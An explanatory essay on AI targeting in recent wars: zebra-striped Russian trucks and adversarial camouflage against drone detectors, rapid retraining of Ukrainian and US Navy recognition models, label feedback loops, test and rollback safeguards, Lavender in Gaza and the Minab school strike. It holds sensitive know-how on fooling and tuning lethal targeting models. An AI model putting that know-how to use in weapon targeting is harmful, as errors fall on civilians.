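Russian trucks with zebra stripes appeared in late May 2026. Pro-Russian military bloggers wrote that the stripes were meant to confuse drone guidance, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

There is less agreement about whether the stripes work. Charter 97 (2026) reported that one Russian channel doubted they would affect current software, and UNITED24 Media (2026) reported a Ukrainian commander's claim that striped vehicles were still easy to hit. In comments on the website of RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, an analyst said the effect depends on the drone's sensors and algorithms, and on whether it also has a thermal camera.

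Laboratory results suggest that painted patterns have a limited effect on automated detection. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that patterns optimized to fool a detector were highly effective without practical constraints, but less effective when limited to those an army could realistically apply. Hand-painted stripes are presumably even less effective. Human operators also still fly most of these drones, and they can easily recognize a striped truck.

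Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks out-of-distribution inputs. Engineers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain a model, and Russia could then change the pattern. A truck with swirls has already appeared. Moore similarly said of the tires that six months of retraining is of little use if the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day.

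Suppose an army changes the look of its vehicles every T days and the other side needs R days to retrain its model after each change. If R is less than T, the model is up to date for this share of the time:

1 − R/T

If retraining takes 30 days and the disguise changes every 90, the model is up to date two thirds of the time. In Moore's example, retraining takes about 180 days and the disguise changes every 181, so the model is up to date less than 1% of the time. Real fleets change more gradually because repainting thousands of trucks takes time, and an outdated model may still recognize some vehicles in the new disguise.

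There is little public evidence on either number. Nobody seems to have published month-by-month accuracy figures for a recognizer at the front. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drone equipment that became obsolete within three months because of jamming, not a change in the targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that developers can quickly retrain the small models that run on drones, which would shorten R.

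The stripes could even help an attacker. The painted trucks are Urals and KAMAZes, which civilian companies also use, and the stripes make the army's trucks easier to tell from civilian ones. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that engineers could train drones to look for the stripes.

A riskier response would be to train the software to ignore paint. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that models learn from features such as colors and patterns. Forest green paint and the "Z" symbol on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues. Engineers could randomly vary the colors in the training images, the method that helped radar networks ignore the ground. The model would then find more striped trucks, but it would rely more on a truck's shape, which is the same whether an army or a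 cement company owns it.

### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian airbases with small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia on trucks. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU targeted five bases and hit aircraft at four. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that the attack destroyed more than 40 aircraft, while IEEE Spectrum reports up to 41 destroyed or damaged. According to National Security Journal, the SBU said the drones combined AI algorithms with manual control.

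Several outlets reported that the software had learned to recognize bombers from pictures taken at an aviation museum in Poltava, Ukraine, but the sourcing is weak. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* attributed the story to an outlet called Clash Report. GIPI's *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks* traced it to the Ukrainian website Antikor, which credited the pictures to military intelligence, a different agency from the SBU. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Ukraine’s AI Drone Strike That Cost Russia $7 Billion* stated the museum training as fact.

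If the story is true, the museum was a good place to gather training data. It displays Tu-95MS, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3 bombers, and Russia can't quickly replace its own bombers with aircraft of a different shape. Almost nothing civilian on a bomber base looks like these aircraft, so even a model with a fairly high error rate would put few civilian objects on a target list.

The museum pictures would still have differed from the real targets. DroneXL (2024) reported in October that the Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, one of the bases the SBU later hit, had up to 20 tires on each wing. The museum's bombers presumably had none. But we can't learn from the attack whether software recognizes a bomber under tires, because operators could steer the drones themselves. CSIS also lists early warning aircraft among the losses, but the reports about the museum mention only bombers, so either the software had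 other training images or people chose some of the targets.

### Soldiers in civilian vehicles

Soldiers in this war also travel by motorcycle, van and civilian car. They may choose these vehicles because they are cheap, fast and easier to replace than armored ones, rather than to deceive. This is concept shift, and a model trained on older images may miss these soldiers. Retraining the model on images of vans lets it detect them but also puts civilians at greater risk.

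Suppose soldiers and civilians drive the same vans and the camera can't see inside. Then p(x|military) = p(x|civilian), and whatever threshold the operators choose,

P(marked | military van) = P(marked | civilian van)

To find 90% of the soldiers' vans, the software has to mark 90% of all vans. On a road at the front where 900 of 1,000 vans carry soldiers, it marks 810 soldiers' vans and 90 civilian ones, so its precision is 90%. In a town farther back where only 10 of 1,000 carry soldiers, it marks 9 soldiers' vans and 891 civilian ones, so its precision is 1%. If the test images all came from the front, engineers would see only the 90% precision. More pictures of vans wouldn't help, because the pictures don't contain the information needed to tell the two kinds apart.

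Combat footage tends to hide this problem. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) introduced a test set of 18,421 frames from drone videos on Telegram, X and YouTube. Its military classes include "militarized cars" and general-purpose trucks. Such footage is reasonable for testing whether software can follow a vehicle from frame to frame. But a recognizer trained on it would have few examples of civilian cars to compare with military vehicles, because people who post combat videos mostly show enemy vehicles.

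Drones now also strike vehicles in areas where more civilians drive. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026) describes a growing campaign of strikes roughly 35 to 300 kilometers behind the front, with videos of drones patrolling highways and cities. RFE/RL reports that Ukrainian drones have destroyed trucks on roads that civilians share with the Russian military. De Cubber warned that a model trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military.

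Other evidence, such as a gun mounted on the roof or video of soldiers getting out, can distinguish military vans from civilian ones. Location helps too, but volunteers who evacuate civilians also drive vans near the front. A rule that treated every van within five kilometers of enemy trenches as military would put those volunteers on the target list.

### Ruses, perfidy and the attacker's duties

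Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, allows armies to deceive each other with "ruses of war" such as camouflage and decoys. Nets, tires, striped paint and plywood launchers are therefore generally lawful, whether they fool a person or a model.

The treaty forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law of war protects someone or requires him to grant protection, with the intent to betray that trust. A soldier who dresses as a civilian to get close to an enemy and shoot him commits perfidy. Uniformed soldiers who ride in a white van because no army truck is available generally don't, since they aren't using false civilian status to carry out an attack. Fighters must still distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for one, and armies must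 protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks as far as feasible.

Operation Spiderweb hid drones in ordinary-looking trucks, which could have misled Russian guards into treating the trucks as civilian. But deception is perfidy only if it kills, injures or captures a person, so destroying a parked aircraft does not qualify. Any deaths among the crews would raise a harder question.

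The definition applies less clearly to software, which has no trust to betray. If soldiers paint a red cross on a truck so that a drone programmed to spare ambulances lets them through to attack, one could argue that they have betrayed the trust of the commander who chose that setting. Misusing the red cross is unlawful either way.

If one side breaks these rules, the other must still protect civilians. It must verify targets, treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A van can be a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but the attacker has to establish that they are. A detector that marks soldiers' and civilians' vans equally often doesn't help establish this, because a van it marks is no more likely to be in use by soldiers than one it doesn't.

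Calling off an attack requires someone to keep watching the target. The US-made Hornet drone, which Ukraine uses for strikes behind the front, reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" mode in which an operator selects an object and the drone attacks it. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology program, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes the strike. RFE/RL notes that such a mode could let one person oversee several drones at once. An operator who has turned to the next drone may not see that a targeted van has stopped to let children out.

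## Retraining drone targeting models at the front in Ukraine

When Russian forces change how their vehicles look, Ukrainian engineers retrain their recognition models on recent combat video. They have to work fast, because a model deployed after the next change in appearance is already out of date. That leaves less time to check what else retraining has changed, including how often the model marks civilian cars as targets.

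### From combat video to a new model

Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air, which record many terabytes of video a day. Most of the military's training images come from Delta, a command platform where Ukrainian units share data from drones and other sensors.

People then label the images. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that good labels matter far more than the quality of the model. He said the hard part is getting enough properly labeled and cleaned video, rather than enough raw video.

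Engineers usually continue training the existing model on the new images instead of starting over. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train their onboard models on small datasets. The images may come from a company's own missions, social media, or a set the military selects from its larger collection.

The model then has to fit on the drone's processor. One method of compression, quantization, rounds each of the model's internal weights w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

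w′ = s · round(w/s)

Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size s changes it by at most s/2. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts their memory use by three quarters, but the small rounding errors can add up across the network. Steckler reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that the best detectors for small onboard devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Testers need to run the compressed model on the drone's own chip, because a score from before compression may be too high.

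Developers can release a retrained model quickly. Kreps describes in *AI on the Frontline* (2025) how developers added features to Delta, including target recognition, while units were fighting, and delivered updates in days instead of months. According to Steckler, Ukraine has also cut the time to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. That figure covers whole systems, and he doesn't say how much testing a new model for an approved drone receives.

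### Who can train on Ukraine's data

Ukraine has two platforms on which companies can train models with military data. One of them, the Brave1 Dataroom, was built with Palantir and dates from January 2026, when Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported on it in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June.

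Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* explains that the Dataroom first focused on intercepting aerial threats such as Russia's Shahed attack drones. This is probably one of the safer uses of rapid retraining. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so an interceptor is more likely to mistake a friendly drone for a Shahed than to mistake an airliner for one.

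The other platform, Avengers Labs, also covers targets on the ground. It holds 5 million labeled frames of tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry lists no civilian objects, although civilian vehicles may well appear in the frames.

The ministry describes two common uses for the resulting models. In one, an operator selects a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the attack. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the operator ultimately decides whether to engage. In describing the second use, the ministry doesn't say when the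 operator would make that decision.

On March 12, 2026, Ukraine announced that allies could train drone software on its data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Britain signed an agreement on August 24 that made it the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). A month later, the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). The ministry particularly wants technology that works when communications fail.

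Companies submit their training and validation code to a secure platform and can't copy the footage. Ukraine also anonymizes the data and delays its release to protect soldiers. These precautions are sensible, but a developer who can't browse the images may find it harder to notice wrong labels or civilian vehicles missing from the data. If Britain later used such a model in another theater, five million frames from Ukraine would contain little information about the vehicles farmers drive in the new theater.

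The ministry says that a system trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets. The 70% figure seems to be the share of targets found, and the ministry gives no false alarm rate. One false alarm per stream would mean more than 100,000 a month. The 70% presumably refers to targets that people had already identified, because nobody has a complete list of the targets in all that video.

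### Project AMMO and underwater mines

The US Navy has a similar program, Project AMMO, for drones that search for mines. It started the program in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Separate companies provide the tools for each step. Latent AI, for example, compresses models for the drones' processors and reports that the compressed models run four times as fast and use 20% less power.

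The Navy needs to retrain these models because the seabed differs from place to place. A mine on sand looks different from one among rocks or debris, and officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that the bottom of the Red Sea doesn't look like the bottom off Hawaii. The Navy can now send a new model to a drone when it surfaces, without taking it out of the water.

At an exercise in fall 2023, these tools cut the time needed to update a model by 97%, ExecutiveBiz reported. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* says the time fell from six months to a few days. Latent AI instead reports an 18-fold reduction, to about ten days if the starting point was also six months. *Mean time to effect* (2026), from the software company Domino, says retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days.

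In 2026, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the work. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year (*US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system*). This is a forecast by the company selling the system rather than a test result, and none of the figures above measure the updated models' accuracy.

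False detections are also less dangerous in mine hunting than in attacks on vehicles. Sailors review the images, so mistaking a fish trap for a mine usually just wastes time, although a missed mine can sink a ship. The Navy plans to extend AMMO beyond mines, and false detections could become much more dangerous if the software is used to find enemy ships among fishing boats.

### Forgetting older classes

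A model that learns to recognize striped trucks can become worse at recognizing buses. Training changes the model's weights to reduce its error on the new images, but the same weights also determine how it classifies everything else. Let g_new be the direction in which changing the weights raises the error on the new images fastest, and g_old the same for the older images. Training moves the weights a small step η against g_new, which changes the error on the older images by approximately

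−η (g_old · g_new)

If the two directions mostly agree, the product is positive and both errors fall, but if they conflict, the product is negative and the model gets worse at its older task. Engineers call a large decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing older images into each round of training, if they still have those images and take the time.

Detectors can also forget because of how people label the new images. Suppose labelers working quickly draw boxes around the striped trucks but not around the pedestrians beside them. Ordinary training treats everything outside a box as background, so the model learns to ignore pedestrians it used to detect. If nobody labels the pedestrians in the test images either, the test score won't reflect the loss.

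### Test images that are too similar

Neighboring frames of a drone video are almost identical, so splitting them randomly between training and test sets inflates the test score, as it probably did with the ATRNet-STAR radar images. Ukraine's defense minister said in March that the country's labeled frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If the 5 million frames came from 25,000 flights, at 200 per flight, a random split would put frames from nearly every flight in both sets.

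Engineers can test the model better by putting all the data from each flight in either the training set or the test set. Better still, they can train on flights through June and test on flights from July, which is closer to how the army will use the model.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can overfit it to the conditions of its tests. The model may then do worse in other environments, even ones in its training data. A model that engineers update weekly for trenches in the Donbas could therefore become less suitable for use in a city.

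### Labels from unverified strikes

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that Delta records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day. These records would be a convenient source of training labels, because someone has already decided what each object was. The ministry doesn't say whether it uses them this way.

Retraining on strike records is risky because they show what the operator believed the target was, which may be wrong. Suppose drones hit 1,000 vans that operators took for military ones, and 150 were civilian. If all 1,000 enter the dataset as military, a model that reproduces the labels perfectly will appear to have 100% precision on these vans, when its precision is actually 85%. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the errors share a cause, such as mud on the vans or the road they were using, and the model can learn that cause as a sign of a military vehicle.

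Nobody can inspect 6,600 sites a day behind enemy lines. But one analyst could review a random 100 of the videos in a little over three hours, at two minutes each. A second person who doesn't know the operator's decision could mark each object as military, civilian or unclear, and engineers could leave the unclear ones out of training.

### A model that learns from its own choices

The problem gets worse if the old model's output determines which images people label. Suppose a week of video contains 100 military vehicles and the model marks 70 of them. Busy analysts check only those marks, so the other 30 vehicles are never labeled. Engineers then train a new version, which finds 68 of the 70 labeled vehicles and none of the others. It appears to find 97% of military vehicles when tested on the labeled data, but it actually finds 68%, slightly fewer than the old version's 70%.

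False alarms can become permanent in the same way. If the old model marks ten civilian vans as military vehicles and a hurried analyst approves six, those six enter the training set with the wrong label. The next model is likely to mark similar vans with more confidence, which makes the next analyst more likely to approve them.

To break this cycle, people need to label some randomly chosen frames in full without seeing the model's marks. That would reveal the 30 missed vehicles and any civilians the model overlooked. This is slow because most drone frames show fields and empty roads.

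### A higher average with more civilian errors

An update can improve the main test score while putting more civilians at risk. The figures in the example below are invented. The test set comes from the front and has 800 military and 200 civilian vehicles. On a road farther back, only 1 in 100 vehicles is military.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: military vehicles found | 560 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
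| Test set: civilian vehicles marked | 10 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Test set: overall accuracy | 75% | 89% |
| Test set: precision | 98% | 96% |
| Road: military vehicles found | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Road: civilian vehicles marked | 495 of 9,900 | 1,485 of 9,900 |
| Road: precision | 12% | 6% |

In the test, the new model's accuracy is 14 points higher than the old model's and its precision is almost the same, but it marks civilian vehicles as military three times as often. On the road, it finds 20 more military vehicles and wrongly marks 990 more civilian ones.

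Such a trade could result from an otherwise useful improvement. Militarnyi's *AI Helps Ukrainian Defense Forces Track Thousands of Enemy Targets* reports that engineers keep training the Avengers model to recognize vehicles in difficult conditions, such as tanks hidden in forests. A model trained to identify a tank from a few visible edges may also mistake a tractor under trees for one. Steckler describes a similar problem with self-driving cars, where training on crash data made evasive maneuvers so aggressive that they caused more crashes.

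### Whether to release an update untested

The argument for releasing an updated model immediately is that keeping an outdated one in use can also lead to deaths. The old model may miss a rocket launcher that then fires on a town, or soldiers may have to do in person what a working drone could have done from a distance. Steckler writes that for a nation fighting for its survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. A soldier told him that his unit didn't worry about technology failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

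This only works if someone notices. Suppose there is a probability p that a new version is worse than the old one. If it is better, it prevents an amount of harm g each day. If it is worse, it causes extra harm b each day until its users notice after t days. Suppose also that a test would take d days and reliably catch a bad version. Testing first is then the less harmful choice if

p · b · t > (1 − p) · g · d

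For example, if p = 0.1, the daily harms are equal and the test takes three days, testing is better when a bad version would go unnoticed for more than 27 days. A unit whose drones start missing tanks will probably notice within days, so the soldier has a point about that kind of failure. But the unit may never learn that its drones have started hitting civilian vans, because the video ends on impact and the strike is recorded as a destroyed target.

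The formula also adds together harms to different people. Soldiers and the towns they defend gain most from an early release, while people driving near the front bear much of the added risk. Opponents of unvalidated releases can therefore object that each one tests a model on people who never agreed to it, even if it saves lives on balance.

The objection to rapid release is that the army is using people to discover a fault it could have found on recorded video. Defenders can reply that armies don't ask civilians to consent to any weapon, tested or not, which is true but doesn't fully answer the objection. The objection is strong when a test would take an afternoon, and weaker when it would take months or when the alternative is to keep using a model that is already failing.

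Many of the civilians near Ukraine's front are Ukrainians, who have a stake in the country's defense and a government that answers to them. Ukraine therefore has a somewhat better claim to take risks on their behalf, though this is not the same as having their individual consent. An ally that used the same model in a distant war could not make that claim about the people living there.

### Safeguards before and after release

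The documented safeguards mostly apply before training or after release. Ukraine screens the companies that join Avengers Labs, but the criteria in the ministry's announcement cover ownership, sanctions and where a company operates, not how its models perform. Reuters reported that in AMMO, the Navy can monitor models in the field, identify failures and send corrections. Fiddler AI says the project uses its software to detect drift in the images. People also review detections in both programs, at least for some uses.

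To fill part of the gap between training and release, engineers could test each update on a fixed set of images of local cars, buses, tractors and people, and reject it if it marked more of the vehicles as military or missed more of the people than the current model did. The ministry's announcement doesn't mention such a test, though Ukraine may have one. If a model makes no errors on 300 independent civilian vehicles, testers can be about 95% confident that it wrongly marks fewer than 1% of vehicles like them as military. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 vehicles, again with no errors.

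Developers must not be able to retry the test until they pass. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a team submits 20 bad versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The testers should therefore hide the images from developers, limit the number of attempts and regularly add new images. They would also need a different set of images for each theater.

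Engineers can next run the new model on live video without letting it control a weapon or show its marks to operators, which is called shadow mode. Ukraine could do this with video that already reaches Delta, so the drones would not have to carry both models. If the old and new models give different results for 200 of 10,000 vehicles, analysts can check those 200 first. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because both models may make the same mistake.

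A staged release gives the update to a few units before the rest. This limits how many people a bad version can harm, but it is a poor way to find rare errors. If a fault causes one wrongful strike in 1,000 flights, it has only about a 5% chance of causing one in the first 50. Staging therefore makes more sense after the civilian test than in place of it.

Rollback means returning to the previous version of a model when the new one fails. Units need to keep the old model and know which version each drone is running. Kreps recommends recording the model version, threshold and supporting evidence with every AI-assisted recommendation, which would also help investigators find other strikes that relied on a faulty version. Units can't roll back the model on a drone that has already lost its link. The old model may also still fail to recognize the vehicles that prompted the update.

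Someone also has to decide whether to release each update. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, recommends that the US military clarify who has authority over AI systems at each stage of their use. The developer who trained an update and the unit waiting for it both have reasons to approve it quickly, so a separate tester should be able to block it. To prevent long delays, the army could set a deadline of a day or two for urgent updates and let commanders use the old model in the meantime.

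Commanders should also be able to refuse an update. A defense official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler attributes the decision to a lack of doctrine and training. A short list of what the new version gets wrong more often than the old one would help a captain in that position judge the risk.

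## Lavender in Gaza and the Minab school: when people and buildings change

Ukrainian engineers retrain their models on recent video of vehicles, but armies also choose targets from stored records, such as a person's phone contacts or a database entry that describes a building as a naval base. A record can be accurate when it is created and wrong by the time an army uses it. The Israeli military reportedly used a program called Lavender to score how likely Gaza's residents were to be militants, while the war kept changing how they lived. In Iran, US missiles hit a school that American records still listed as a military site.

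### How Lavender is said to work

The main public account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The Guardian's parallel report, archived by the AI Incident Database, drew on the same six officers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

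According to the officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The model learned from data on known operatives, then looked for similar patterns among the territory's 2.3 million residents. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and the army often bombed them at home.

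A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, describes a similar system without naming it. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

A source who worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers in the training data. A model trained this way is more likely to mark people who communicate like civil defense workers. This is a labeling error, and it would have put civilians at risk even if nothing in Gaza had changed.

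The Israeli military denies much of this account. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It told +972 that its systems are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify each target. Schrader (2024) reports in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* that a military spokesman later defended Lavender as software for collecting and analyzing information.

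The main dispute is therefore over how much people relied on the software. One officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checked only that the target was a man.

### The check that found 10% errors

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. Because the sample came from the people marked, the 90% is an estimate of precision, the share of marked people who were affiliated with Hamas. For a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

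The result also depends on how staff decided who belonged to Hamas. If they used the same phone records as the model, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. Affiliation with Hamas is a looser standard than membership in its armed wing, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks. If one in ten of the people counted as correctly identified was a civilian employee, 81% of those marked were militants.

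A later legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point repeats the 10% error rate but attributes it to +972, so it isn't a second measurement.

A senior officer identified as B. said that the army also lowered the score threshold for attacks on days without enough targets. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. B. said that when the army defined Hamas operatives more broadly, the software began marking many civil defense workers and police officers.

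If the scores are informative, people just below the old threshold are less likely to be militants than those above it. Suppose the check covered a list of 20,000 people with 90% precision. The army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, 60% of whom were militants. Precision over the whole list would be

(18,000 + 10,200) / 37,000 ≈ 76%

The number of people wrongly marked would rise from 2,000 to 8,800. These figures are invented, but they show why a check at one threshold can't justify using a lower one.

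### How war changes the people a model scores

Lavender was built to find militants in Gaza and was used there, so it wasn't moved to a new theater. But the war changed how Gaza's residents lived. What follows is an inference from how such models work, not a measurement of Lavender's errors.

In peacetime, militants may change addresses more often than other people to avoid surveillance. Concept shift occurs once bombing has driven most residents from their homes, because a recent move no longer distinguishes militants from anyone else.

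Suppose 10,000 of a territory's 1 million adults are militants, and a model uses only two features, a recent change of address and a recent change of phone. For simplicity, suppose the two features are independent among militants and among everyone else.

| | Before the war | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| Militants with each feature | 30% | 80% |
| Other adults with each feature | 3% | 80% |
| Militants with both | 900 | 6,400 |
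| Other adults with both | 891 | 633,600 |
| Chance that a person with both is a militant | About 50% | 1% |

A model trained before the war would still give each of these people a score of about 50%. If the army marked everyone with that score, the list would grow from fewer than 2,000 people to 640,000, and someone would surely notice. But if it marked only 2,000 of them, the list would be about as long as before, and about 99% of the people on it wouldn't be militants.

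A real model uses many more features, and some may remain informative during a war. Engineers may also have corrected Lavender for displacement. The example therefore shows how such a model could fail but doesn't measure how much accuracy Lavender lost.

Phones cause a different problem. One officer told +972 that in war Palestinians "change phones all the time", giving them to a friend or a wife or losing them. The model might score the phone's old owner correctly, but the army might then attach that score to the new owner. B. said it was a common mistake to bomb a son, an older brother or another man the target had given his phone to.

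Listening for a man's voice can't catch that mistake, but it could still provide a warning. If women answered a growing share of the marked phones, analysts would have reason to suspect that many other phones had changed hands too.

People's contacts change as well. People in a shelter may join message groups to find water or missing relatives without knowing who else is in them. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional man who gets a high risk score partly because he has called members of an opposing army and traveled near one of its bases. A displaced person could end up with similar links just by moving into a neighborhood where fighters live.

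Staff did their check during the war, when some of this disruption had already begun, so the 90% figure is more relevant than one from a peacetime test. But people kept moving and changing phones afterward. B. also said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief may affect judgment, but deciding whether the software was better would require comparing its current error rate with that of analysts who had time to investigate.

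### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, based on officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

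President Trump initially blamed Iran. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The US government still hasn't publicly accepted responsibility.

Sources disagree about the death toll. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave the same total in April, with a slightly different breakdown. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescue workers, also reported at least 156 deaths.

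Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. But Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths in March, and Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* gives 168 as the Iranian authorities' final count. The figure of 156 has the more detailed breakdown, but these sources don't explain the difference.

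The school had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating the school from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times found that work on the walls and entrances appeared complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

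### The record that nobody corrected

The US military's target record still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target development database, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

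That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US military also used old target data in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of it 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall and the play markings had appeared, and could already have shown that the site had changed. The age of the images therefore doesn't fully explain the error. Someone still had to compare them with older images and check the classification.

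Officials said that staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and that the system recommended it as a target for the first day. None of these accounts describes a computer vision model mistaking the school for a naval building. The available evidence therefore points to outdated data rather than a recognition model failing in a new theater. The case resembles concept shift in that the correct label for the same coordinates had changed, but someone could have corrected the database entry without retraining any model.

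### AI, human error and speed

Early reports mostly blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said in March that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) quotes officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause, but he also writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision.

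Accounts of the investigation published in September give AI a larger role. Officials said some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both statements could be true, because software can work as its maker intended and still contribute to a wrongful strike if users think it performs a check that it doesn't. Albergotti's sources argued that AI might have prevented the error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. But someone would have had to run that search or build it into the software.

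Speed made such misunderstandings more dangerous. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. The officials weren't sure that a review would have caught the error.

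Let N be the number of targets, r the share whose records wrongly describe a civilian site as military, and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The expected number of such sites that an army strikes is

N × r × (1 − c)

Suppose r is 1%. With 100 targets and reviewers who catch 90% of the errors, the expected number of missed errors is 0.1. With 1,000 targets and reviewers who catch only half, it is 5, or fifty times as many. The records are equally accurate in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the army using more of them and checking them less well.

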